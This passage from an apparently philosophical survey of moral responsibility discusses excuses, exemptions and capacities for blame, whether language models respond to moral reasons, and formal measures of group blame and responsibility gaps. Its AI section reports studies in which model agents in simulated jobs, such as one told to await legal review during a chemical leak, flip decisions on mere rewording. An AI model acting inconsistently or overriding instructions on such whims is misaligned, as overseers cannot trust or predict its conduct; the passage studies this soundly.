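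If Pereboom is right, nobody is blameworthy in the basic sense, but much of moral responsibility remains. People who don't share his scepticism can still accept that the sister's requests make sense whether or not her brother deserves blame.

### Threats

Hypnosis takes away guidance control, but a threat usually doesn't. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint is responding well to reasons, since she would keep the drawer shut if she noticed the gun was a toy. She is responsible for handing over the money, although she has an excellent excuse.

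Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that whether she intended to hand it over depends on the model. She didn't intend it if handing it over is the only action the model includes, but she did if the model also includes refusing and being shot. The second model is better, because people do sometimes refuse. In the first, she is like someone having an epileptic seizure, who really has no alternative.

Once the model includes refusing as an option, the clerk's degree of blameworthiness can be close to 0 because refusing would require such a large sacrifice. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) similarly extends the strategy definition by recording how much a coalition would have had to sacrifice to prevent an outcome. Under this definition, the clerk is blamable for the loss of the money, but the record shows that she could have prevented it only by sacrificing her life.

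However, a threat excuses people only if they act because of it. Suppose the clerk hates the bank and had already decided to give the money to the next person who asked. The robber's gun is real and refusing would be as dangerous as before, so the formula still gives her a degree close to 0. But she would have handed over the money without the gun, so the threat doesn't excuse her. As with Jones, we need to know why she acted, not just what her alternatives were.

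Fear can destroy control altogether. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who is holding a companion on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that he had no alternative at that moment, so he didn't let go intentionally. A climber who calmly opened his hand would, like the ordinary clerk, have a strong excuse for something he chose to do.

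### When does a machine have control?

For current AI systems, Beckers replaces all this with a very weak control condition, under which any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program counts as under the system's control.

Engineers can apply the thin condition without first solving the problem of free will. The condition also gives the right result in simple cases. If a delivery robot's brakes fail and it rolls into a cyclist, the robot did not control the collision.

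But suppose the robot's program makes it turn left at every junction, whatever its sensors detect, and it hits a cyclist on the left. The program ran correctly, so the robot had control in Beckers's sense. Yet it would have turned left whatever reasons there were not to. Fischer and Ravizza say that people under hypnosis aren't responsible because they, too, would act the same way whatever the reasons against it. We could instead require a system's behaviour to change suitably when the relevant facts change, such as whether there is a cyclist at the junction. Engineers could test this without deciding whether the robot has a mind.

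The thin condition also has trouble with manipulation. Suppose an intruder rewrites the program so that the robot steers towards cyclists. If "correct operation" means following whatever code is installed, the robot has full control over the attack. If it means doing what the designers wanted, the attack is not under the robot's control, but neither is any accident caused by the designers' own coding mistakes. A theory of responsibility for AI systems should surely cover some of these accidents.

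Hatcher would object that operating correctly is never enough for blame. He argues that blameworthiness requires a kind of control distinctive of persons, which involves responding to a reason one is conscious of. Nomy Arpaly, by contrast, thinks people can deserve blame for acting on bad motives they aren't aware of. Beckers could accept Hatcher's requirement, because Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blameworthiness. But the bank clerk can explain why she opened the drawer, while a robot that meets only the thin condition need not have acted for any reason.

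## What capacities must a responsible agent have?

We can apply the formulas for blameworthiness to anything that has a set of probabilities and more than one possible action. Suppose an engineer stores a table in a thermostat. According to the table, the pipes in an empty house have a 0.9 chance of bursting on a frosty night if the heating stays off, and a 0.01 chance if it comes on. Because of a badly chosen setting, the heating stays off and the pipes burst. If we count the table as an epistemic state and turning the heating on has no extra cost, the thermostat's degree of blameworthiness is 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89.

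Beckers's Definition 10 gives a similar result if the table counts as a belief. The thermostat's program ran correctly, leaving the heating off caused the damage, and the table assigned a higher probability to damage with the heating off.

Nobody thinks we should blame a thermostat, but the formulas don't rule it out, because whoever uses them has to decide beforehand what counts as an agent. That decision requires knowing which capacities, or standing abilities, make something a candidate for responsibility.

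### Excuses and exemptions

Much of the modern discussion goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson started from what he called reactive attitudes, which are emotions such as resentment and gratitude that respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference other people show us. If someone treads on your hand, it hurts just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but you have much more reason to resent the contempt. When you resent it, you are demanding a certain respect from them.

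An excuse shows that the person didn't ignore this demand. Perhaps they hadn't seen your hand, or someone pushed them. They remain a responsible agent, and you will still expect them to be careful in future. An exemption shows that we can't reasonably make the demand of this agent. Strawson's examples include children, people with severe mental illness and people who entirely lack a moral sense. He thought we take an "objective attitude" towards such agents, meaning we try to manage, treat or train them instead of resenting what they do.

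John, who mistook the treadmill's button for a light switch, has an excuse, while the four-year-old who shot the little girl has an exemption. Ken Parks is harder to classify because he lost the relevant capacities for only one night, but Strawson allowed that an exemption can be temporary.

On one reading of Strawson, people are responsible simply because their community treats them as responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that this view would put a community's practices beyond criticism. A community that resented thermostats, for example, would not be mistaken. R. Jay Wallace replies that responsibility does depend on our practices, but that these include a commitment to fairness, so we can ask when it is fair to hold someone to a moral demand.

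Wallace argues that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they have the powers of reflective self-control, by which he means the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control their behaviour in the light of them. A thermostat has neither power. It responds to the temperature, but not to the fact that a burst pipe would ruin someone's home. In *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, Agule (2017) defends a similar pair of capacities and explains that they are still developing in children and that some mental illnesses impair them.

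### JoJo, the tyrant's son

In Susan Wolf's story, JoJo controls his behaviour well but may be unable to grasp moral reasons. His father, an evil dictator, raises him to share his values, and JoJo becomes the same kind of sadist. He tortures his subjects because he wants to, and he is happy to be the sort of person who wants to. Wolf argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

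JoJo's upbringing matters only because it had this effect. If he had come through the same childhood able to see that torture is wrong, he wouldn't have this defence. Agule takes a similar view of a killer whose parents and public institutions abused and neglected him as a child. Many people blame the killer less when they learn about his past. Agule thinks this past doesn't in itself make the killer less blameworthy, but it may have damaged the capacities he needed, such as empathy.

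JoJo resembles the Sumerian lord who saw nothing wrong with slavery, but not knowing something is different from being unable to learn it. The lord might have changed his mind if someone had given him a good argument. If JoJo could listen to his prisoners every day and still find no reason to stop, he lacks the capacity to grasp moral reasons. If he could see a reason but prefers not to think about it, he has the capacity and is misusing it. Wolf intends JoJo to be incapable, but few real tyrants' sons would fit that description, since someone who complains when others treat him unfairly already has some idea of what it is to wrong a person.

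Attributionists, such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, think JoJo is responsible even if he can't recognize that his cruelty is wrong. His cruelty expresses his own judgment that his subjects' suffering doesn't matter, which they think is enough to hold him accountable. Several of them describe blame as a kind of protest, and JoJo's prisoners can protest whether or not he understands them.

Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, answers attributionists by distinguishing being bad from being blameworthy. He discusses Phineas Gage, a sober and hardworking man who became dissolute and antisocial after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. On Scanlon's view, Gage became responsible for his new ways once the change was permanent, provided he didn't reject his new attitudes. Levy thinks the damage made Gage disagreeable but not blameworthy, because it impaired his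 impulse control and his sense of what was appropriate.

Levy adds a case in which a neuroscientist gives someone a worse character but could reverse the operation. If responsibility depends on whether the change is permanent, then whether we can blame the patient today depends on whether the neuroscientist reverses it tomorrow. That may depend on whether her fridge has preserved the brain tissue she removed. An attributionist could avoid this result by holding the patient responsible whether or not the change is permanent, but that raises the same difficulty as blaming Beth the morning after neuroscientists gave her Ann's values.

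### Which capacities go with which kind of responsibility?

Gary Watson's distinction between attributability and accountability lets us accept part of what each side says about JoJo. The torture is attributable to him because it comes from his values and shows what he stands for, and Watson doesn't consider this judgment superficial. Holding JoJo accountable also involves making demands on him and treating him worse if he doesn't meet them. As Levy explains Watson's view, this is fair only if JoJo had a reasonable opportunity to do better.

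The opportunity can come before the act. Someone who takes a job as a doctor knowing they lack the skills can't use incompetence as an excuse for harming a patient. Agule describes a killer who shoots a friend while delirious, after days of drinking and taking barbiturates with a gun at hand. Watson's condition lets us hold him accountable for the killing if he could have avoided getting into that state. Agule holds that people are responsible only for what they do while they have the relevant capacities, so we would have to blame the killer for getting delirious while armed rather than for the shot.

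David Shoemaker adds a third kind of responsibility, answerability, which here means being open to the question of why you did one thing rather than another. It doesn't mean having a duty to answer, since someone who has done nothing wrong may have excellent reasons to give. The table shows what we assess for each kind of responsibility and the capacity it requires. The last two columns apply this to a psychopath who can't see other people's suffering as a reason, and to a four-year-old.

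| Kind of responsibility | What we assess | Capacity required | Such a psychopath | A four-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Having lasting cares and commitments | Yes, if his aims are stable | Very little |
| Answerability | Judgments about what to do | Weighing reasons for different options | Yes, except about moral reasons | In simple matters |
| Accountability | Regard for other people | Seeing other people's interests and feelings as reasons | No | To a small extent |

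Suppose this psychopath swindles a widow out of her savings. He can explain why he chose her and why he waited until her son was abroad. He knows that fraud is against the rules, the way a tourist knows the local parking rules, but he doesn't see her poverty as a reason not to defraud her. Levy and Shoemaker have argued that someone like this fails to respect others but doesn't disrespect them, because disrespect requires understanding the norms one violates. Her son could reasonably think the man is vile and want him locked up, but see no point in reproaching him.

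It is uncertain whether many real psychopaths are like this. Citing psychological research, Levy supposes that psychopaths can't grasp that hurting someone always counts as a reason against an act. But Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl reported a conflicting result in 2012. They asked 109 prisoners to distinguish acts that would be wrong even without a rule against them from acts that are wrong only because of a rule. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. So a diagnosis of psychopathy isn't enough for an exemption. The study leaves open whether prisoners who sorted the acts correctly also saw harm to others as a reason not to act.

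We often make moral demands of young children before they can fully meet them. When a four-year-old hits his sister, his parents ask him why he did it and tell him to say sorry. He can give a reason ("she took my truck"), and he may already mind that she is crying. Part of the point of scolding him is to help him develop the capacities he will need later. Manuel Vargas similarly justifies our practices of praise and blame as a whole by how well they help people become moral agents.

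Children acquire these capacities gradually, and sooner in some matters than in others. A ten-year-old may be accountable for tormenting a classmate but not for failing to notice that her grandmother is lonely. Exemptions from responsibility therefore have to come in degrees and apply to particular matters, so a program could not represent them by simply marking an agent as responsible or not.

### What would an artificial agent need?

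The least demanding standard comes from the philosopher Moritz Schlick, who proposed in 1930 that asking who is responsible for something means asking whom it would be effective to punish or reward. Many AI systems learn from numerical rewards, so they meet this standard at least as well as people do, as do dogs. Wallace objects that such theories leave out the attitudes involved in blame, which are about what the agent did and not just about how to change its behaviour.

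In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders propose undemanding criteria for moral agency in software. They define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it operates. It is a moral agent if it can also do moral good or harm. The system needs to have these features only at the level of detail at which we choose to observe it. An email filter that learns from experience and deletes an urgent message from a hospital could qualify as a moral agent.

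Floridi and Sanders call the filter accountable, by which they mean that it is a source of good or harm and that we may correct or remove it. They don't conclude that we should blame it. This is almost the opposite of Watson's usage, in which accountability demands more of an agent than attributability does. Their scheme is useful for deciding which program to switch off, but most philosophers would say that such a filter is only causally responsible for the harm.

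Christian List sets a higher bar, which he first developed for companies and other groups with Philip Pettit. An agent is fit to be held responsible if:

1. it faces a morally significant choice;
2. it has the understanding and evidence it needs to make moral judgments about its options; and
3. it has the control it needs to choose between them.

The thermostat fails the second condition. List doesn't require the agent to have feelings. He thinks a company can meet all three conditions although it has no conscious experience, and in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) he extends the comparison to AI systems.

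Other philosophers think that an agent without feelings can't be responsible. Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that only beings who can experience pain and pleasure can understand what it means to cause them, and that moral agents need this understanding. Kenneth Himma (2009) argues that the usual requirements for moral agency all presuppose consciousness, so whether a machine could be a moral agent depends on whether it could be conscious.

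Another argument appeals to what blame does to people. If Carlsson is right that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty, an agent that can't feel anything can't be blameworthy. Rosen's account of resentment has the same implication, since he thinks resentment includes the thought that the other person deserves to suffer.

The argument from blame is convincing, but it is only about blameworthiness. An agent that can't feel guilt might still weigh moral reasons, act on them and explain its choice. It would then be answerable, in Shoemaker's terms, and we could call it morally responsible in one sense for what it does, although it could never deserve blame. Véliz's argument would rule this out, but it depends on the claim that nobody can understand suffering without being able to suffer. That claim is plausible if understanding suffering means knowing what pain is like. It is less obvious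 that an agent must be able to suffer to understand that other people's pain is a reason not to hurt them.

### Do language models respond to moral reasons?

Researchers have tested how language models, the systems behind chatbots and many software agents, handle moral problems. We can use Wallace's two powers to ask whether a model can pick out the moral reasons in a situation and whether its actions depend on those reasons.

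*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models pick out moral reasons. Six models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about the same stories, and about 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. With 12 published stories, no model did significantly worse than the human group on any of five tasks, such as identifying and weighing the moral features. With 12 new stories that hid these features among irrelevant details, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying them. The comparison was a little unfair to the models, because the researchers used the best human answer to each story but each model's first answer.

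Newer models seem to be less affected by irrelevant material. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 short stories and asked them to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an old chat to the stories, and measured how similar in meaning the new lists were to the old ones. The models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. Lists for stories completely unrelated to each other averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model.

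These figures show that the models' lists stayed on the subject, but not that each list still contained everything important. A list of eight features could lose the one that matters most, such as the fact that a patient refused treatment, and still be very similar overall. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to detect such moral changes.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' moral choices changed when irrelevant material, drawn from 30 short stories and 30 pictures, came before the question. For example, an unpleasant story about a foul smell might come before a question about whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. In one small model, unpleasant stories reduced the average probability of the moral choice by over 30%, even in clear cases like this one. In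 a larger model, GPT-4.1, they often had no significant effect.

Shaw and colleagues point out that people are also sensitive to irrelevant details of their surroundings. In earlier experiments, shoppers were more helpful when they could smell something pleasant, and people near a noisy lawnmower were less helpful. We don't exempt people from responsibility because of this, so a small effect of the same kind in a model isn't a good reason to say it lacks the capacity to respond to reasons.

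Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) report the largest effects, in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They tested nine leading models as software agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak and has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each problem that differed only in wording, combined them with five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. No model behaved coherently in all three jobs.

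Libert and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible, and when the reasons are evenly balanced, something trivial may have to determine the choice, in people as well as in machines. But a conscientious engineer who is torn about a leak doesn't act almost every time she reads one report and almost never when she reads a paraphrase of it.

Libert and colleagues also included versions with extra information that made one option clearly better, such as a manager's permission to stop the leak. They score a model by the geometric mean of its results for stability, consistent responses to rising stakes, decisiveness and avoiding clearly worse options. A program that always stops the leak, whatever it detects, would get full marks on the first three. If we give it 0.5 on the fourth, because it is right in half of the clear cases, its overall score is the fourth root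 of 0.5, or about 0.84. Yet it responds to moral reasons no more than the robot that always turns left. Libert and colleagues describe their conditions as a minimum, and this example shows why meeting them wouldn't be enough.

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible. Kilov and colleagues' 2026 study tested whether models can name moral features, while Libert and colleagues tested what models do. Models may be fairly good at identifying moral reasons and much worse at acting on them. Kilov and colleagues warn against inferring how models behave in practice from how well they analyze moral questions. But this explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two studies used different tasks and measures.

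### Tracking reasons and understanding them

A model could also respond to moral reasons reliably without understanding them. Libert and colleagues cite work by Haas and colleagues, who call this the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes the ability to use moral information from moral agency, which it defines as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. It concludes that current language models lack moral competence if that competence also requires motivation and concern for others.

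Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be responsible at all. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty but not mistaken, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet thinks a language model's output likewise means nothing to the model. The model calculates probabilities for the next word (or part of a word), and the program picks one, often partly by chance. A random pick isn't a choice, and on Keshet's view nothing in this process makes the output the model's own in the way a promise belongs to the person who makes it.

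Keshet is right that randomness doesn't create responsibility. But the rest of the argument moves too quickly from how a model works to what it can't do. Keshet allows that thoughts with real meaning may be physical processes, so a description of a mechanism can't by itself show that meaning is absent. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, with no sampling until the model is in use, but developers now also train many models by rewarding outputs the models have sampled. This doesn't show that the models understand anything, but it means we can't rule out understanding just by saying they learned to predict text.

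Keshet's point about commitment is stronger, and the experiments support it. If a software agent's decision about a chemical leak reverses when we rephrase the report, it is hard to see what the agent was committed to. An apology from the same system would also mean little. Michael McKenna and others describe holding someone responsible as a kind of conversation, in which one person objects to what another did and the other explains or apologises. Language models can explain and apologise fluently. But McKenna thinks the conversation begins with an act that shows good or ill will, and a fluent apology doesn't prove there was any will behind the act.

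On current evidence, we should exempt language models from blame and take Strawson's objective attitude towards them. That means testing, retraining and restricting them, and holding people answerable for the harm the models cause. This could change if a future system recognised moral reasons in unfamiliar situations and acted on them however we described the facts, because it would then have a good claim to meet List's conditions. Véliz and Himma would still ask whether it felt anything, which these tests could not establish.

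## How is responsibility shared when many agents act?

A hundred fishermen live by a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish this year, all the fish will die out. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish whatever he does, so he catches as much as he can. All 100 overfish, and the fish die out. Friedenberg and Halpern use this version of the tragedy of the commons to show why the degree of blameworthiness doesn't work for groups.

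One fisherman's restraint would save the fish only if exactly nine of the others overfished. Suppose he thinks each of the other 99 has an independent 0.2 chance of overfishing. His degree of blameworthiness is then at most the probability that exactly nine do, which is about 0.0017. If he thinks most of them will overfish, it is practically 0. Using better probabilities solved this problem for the doctor who hadn't read the warnings, but it can't solve it here, because the fishermen in the story predicted exactly what happened.

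Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed the problem in a similar example, where they found it disconcerting that each fisherman could get much less than the equal share we might intuitively give him, which here would be a hundredth. But the figures can also be too high. If each fisherman thinks the others have a 0.1 chance of overfishing, δ is about 0.13, and a hundred such figures add up to 13, so the individual degrees are not shares of a whole.

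### What could the group have done?

Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to ask what the fishermen could have done together. They might have installed sensors to monitor catches, fined anyone who overfished, or persuaded politicians to set a legal limit. Modelling all these plans in detail would be very difficult, so Friedenberg and Halpern compare two epistemic states, one with the probabilities as things stood and the other with the probabilities if the group had carried out a particular plan. The formula is the same as for one agent, but δ is now how much less likely the plan would have made the outcome, and the extra cost includes organising the plan and carrying it out. The group's overall degree is the highest result for any feasible plan.

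Suppose the fish had a 0.99 chance of dying out, and fines would have cut this to 0.09 at an extra cost of 20. With N = 100, the fishermen's degree as a group is 0.9 × (100 − 20) / 100 = 0.72. If no two of them spoke the same language, the same plan might have cost 95, and the degree would be only 0.045. Whether the fishermen would have wanted to fine each other doesn't matter, as long as they could have.

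On this measure, a group's degree of responsibility is never lower than that of a smaller group within it, because the larger group could always have followed the smaller group's plan. Some of the measures in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) lack this property. They can assign a group less responsibility than one of its members if that member took a risk that someone else's action happened to make harmless.

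### Dividing the group's degree

To divide the group's degree among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms:

1. Efficiency: the members' shares add up to the degree of the whole group.
2. Symmetry: renaming the members doesn't change their shares.
3. Strong monotonicity: if a member adds at least as much to the degree of every group in one situation as in another, her share is at least as large in the first situation.

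Only one method satisfies all three, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the benefits of cooperation. If there are n agents and gb(S) is the degree of a group S, agent j's share is:

the sum, over all groups S that include j, of (|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n! × (gb(S) − gb(S without j))

Here |S| is the number of agents in S. The factorials arise because we imagine the agents joining the group one at a time, note how much each adds to the group's degree on joining, and average this over every possible order.

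Suppose a pipe bursts, and Maria has the only key to the room with the valve. She could have tried to close the valve alone by hand, with a 0.6 chance of preventing a flood. Paul has a wrench that would have made success certain, but he couldn't have got into the room without her. Neither does anything, and the building floods. If we ignore costs, the degree is 0.6 for Maria alone, 0 for Paul alone and 1 for the two together.

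| Order of joining | Maria adds | Paul adds |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, then Paul | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Paul, then Maria | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The Shapley value gives Maria the 0.6 she could have achieved alone and splits the other 0.4 equally, so her share is 0.8 and Paul's is 0.2. This is better than giving Paul 0, since he had a wrench and did nothing. But suppose Maria asked him for the wrench, he refused, and she then gave up. The shares would stay the same because the pair could still have prevented the flood, yet most of us would say that all of the extra 0.4 is Paul's fault. The Shapley value depends on what each group could have done, not on who stopped the group from doing it.

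### A committee of seven

Friedenberg and Halpern apply their method to a committee of seven that votes on a bill everyone thinks should pass. It needs four votes, but members 1 to 5 vote no, perhaps to please their constituents, and the bill fails.

Member 1 thought each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that any n members could have applied social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, to raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. Given her beliefs, the group's degree is 0.390 and her share is 0.073.

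We can reconstruct the group's figure. With member 1 voting no, the bill had a 0.544 chance of passing. If all seven had applied pressure, each of the other six would have had a 95% chance of voting yes, and the bill would have had a 0.998 chance of passing. The difference, δ, is about 0.453. The plan costs 700, and the published figures fit N = 5,000, which gives 0.453 × (5,000 − 700) / 5,000 = 0.390.

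The table shows how the results change with the beliefs, costs and vote of the member in question.

| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's degree | Member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure raises each chance by only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
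| 5 | The others start with a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 2 has a larger share than member 1 because it would have been easier for her to change her vote. The group's degree stays the same, since the best plan for all seven didn't require her to change her vote. Member 3's share is also larger than member 1's, although the group's degree is lower, because what she does with her own vote matters more when pressure doesn't work well. Even member 6 gets a small share, because she could have put pressure on the others.

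We can't add up the figures in the last column to get the group's degree, because each uses a different member's beliefs or costs. Their total, which leaves out the seventh member, is 0.487, and this doesn't match the group's degree on any row. The shares add up only within a single row. By member 1's beliefs, for example, the other six members have shares of about 0.053 each, which together with her own 0.073 make up the group's degree of 0.390.

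Friedenberg and Halpern say it isn't clear what a group's beliefs would be. They suggest we could use the beliefs society would expect a reasonable person to have, which would give one set of shares that adds up to the whole. But a member who had good reason to be more pessimistic than the others would then lose any excuse her own beliefs gave her.

### Chockler and Halpern's measure

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had suggested a different starting point for dividing a group's blameworthiness, the degree of responsibility from *Responsibility and blame*. An agent who was a cause of the outcome has a degree of 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change for the outcome to depend on that agent. An agent who wasn't a cause has a degree of 0.

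If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, we have to switch five votes before any one of the remaining six is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1. We have to change what 90 of the fishermen did before the next one makes a difference, so each fisherman has a degree of 1/91.

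These degrees don't add up to a fixed total either. The total is 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. The degrees measure how close each agent was to being decisive, which is useful to know, but they leave out what the agents believed and what they would have had to give up to act differently.

It also counts changes without considering their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of a voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls only one, both supporting the winner. If the first voter can split her votes, dividing them equally between the candidates would make the single vote decisive. That counts as one change, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If she can't split them, his vote can never matter, and his degree is 0. His responsibility for the result surely doesn't depend that much on a rule about what someone else may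 do with her votes.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, unlike their degree of responsibility, depends on the agent's beliefs. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent considers possible. If ten marksmen know that exactly one of them has live bullets, but not which one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### Can blame always be divided?

The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that we can't always divide a group's responsibility among its members. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how all the ingredients combine, so no single ingredient contributes a particular amount. A group may be to blame without any member having a share of the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern note that Cooper would presumably reject the efficiency axiom. Their measure of the group's degree of blameworthiness doesn't depend on that axiom, so he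 could accept the measure without accepting the shares they assign to individual members.

A simpler case gives another reason to doubt the axiom. Two men push a car over a cliff with its owner inside. The car is too heavy for one man to move, so either could have saved the owner by refusing. If we ignore costs, the degree is 1 for each man alone and 1 for the pair, and the Shapley value gives them 0.5 each. If the job had needed three men, each would get only a third. But recruiting an accomplice doesn't make anyone less guilty of murder. If each man knows the others will push, the original formula correctly gives him a degree of 1, however many men there are.

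So sharing blame with others doesn't by itself reduce anyone's blame. Shares make more sense for dividing damages. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then try to recover part of the money from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez, who found that the Shapley value gives reasonable results, in line with some earlier court decisions, when judges divide damages between people who acted one after another.

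We may also be wrong to build up joint responsibility from what each person is responsible for alone. *Joint responsibility without individual control* (2011) describes people who seem jointly responsible for an outcome that none of them controls, though none would seem responsible if natural causes replaced the others. Similarly, if one man overfishes a lake where a disease is about to kill all the fish anyway, we wouldn't hold him responsible for the empty lake. But if 99 other fishermen take the place of the disease, it seems wrong to let all 100 use the defence that the lake would have been emptied anyway.

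### When is no individual responsible?

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of attributing responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. Philip Pettit later described a "problem of no hands", in which a group is responsible but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, replied that such conclusions are drawn too quickly. But they later showed that some voting rules make it hard to avoid a responsibility gap, where a harm occurs and no individual meets the conditions for responsibility.

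Suppose a committee of three votes separately on whether a candidate is good enough at research, teaching and administration, and must appoint her if a majority approves her on each.

| Member | Research | Teaching | Administration | Is she suitable overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Appointed |

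The committee appoints the candidate even though every member thinks she is unsuitable. We could hold the second and third members responsible for the finding about research, the first and third for the one about teaching, and so on. Responsibility is then "fragmented", because different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) prove that, for a large class of decisions, a procedure without a dictator can rule out responsibility gaps only if it allows this kind of fragmentation.

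Whether there is a gap depends on what we mean by "responsible". Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, imagine three people who vote by secret ballot to kill a cat. None of them could have guaranteed its survival, so nobody is responsible on the strategy definition from the unlocked gun example. Braham and van Hees ask instead whether each person did what was most likely to prevent the outcome. None of the three did, so all of them are responsible, as most people would say. The gap is therefore a fault in the strategy definition. The degree of blameworthiness supports the same conclusion, because if each voter thought the other two were as likely to spare the cat as to kill it, there was a 0.5 chance that one vote would decide the outcome, and δ is 0.5.

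A theorem about that definition has the same weakness. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, require that someone be responsible whichever way a yes-or-no decision goes. If everyone knows what has happened so far, this is possible only if, however the process unfolds, one person could at some point have guaranteed either answer. They call such an arrangement an elected dictatorship. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question or leave it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. Under the definition, the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, and its members are responsible for nothing. It is reasonable to hold the dean responsible, but members who vote for something disgraceful should bear some responsibility too.

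### Taking decisions in turn

Sometimes we can close a responsibility gap by having people act in turn, so that each knows what those before them did. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a dance team of one woman and two men. Each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume, and to enter a competition, the woman and at least one man must wear the same colour. If they choose without consulting each other and all pick different colours, none of them could have guaranteed a match, and nobody is responsible.

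If the woman chooses first, each man could match her, so both are responsible if neither does. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and regard it as a fault because each man can blame the other. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, and neither man could have guaranteed a match. She alone is responsible if the team is disqualified, so there is neither a gap nor diffusion.

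In another of their cases, from Shi's *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), the gap remains whichever agent acts first. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board decides first and refuses, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The board couldn't have guaranteed his survival, since the governor might have refused too, and the governor couldn't overrule the board. So neither is responsible on the strategy definition, and the same is true if the governor decides first and refuses.

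### Higher-order responsibility

Shi proposed that someone can be responsible for the gap itself. If the board had supported clemency, the governor could have saved the prisoner, and would have been responsible for the death if he had refused. So the board could have made sure that someone was responsible if the prisoner died. It didn't, so it has second-order responsibility for his death.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) extends this to longer chains. Three factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, then B, then C.

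| What happens | Who is responsible for the dead fish? |
|---|---|
| Only C dumps | C (first-order) |
| A doesn't dump, B does | B (second-order) |
| A dumps | A (third-order) |

C could have saved the fish if A and B had both held back, so it has ordinary, first-order responsibility in the first row. B couldn't guarantee that the fish would survive, but by holding back it could have guaranteed that C would be responsible if they died. If A dumps, neither B nor C can do anything about the fish or the gap. A could have guaranteed that one of the others would be responsible, at the first or second order, for any deaths.

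Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable at the start, someone is responsible for it at some order no higher than n. They prefer assigning responsibility this way to blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. In the second row, if C also dumps, that group is B and C together, and each could blame the other.

However, the orders don't match how responsible the factories seem. If A dumps, its poison alone is enough to kill all the fish, yet A's responsibility is only third-order. If B and C then dump too, they have no responsibility at any order. This may be right if the fish were already dead. But if the three loads mix before they reach the fish, the case is like the two bullets that strike together, and each factory is a cause of the deaths.

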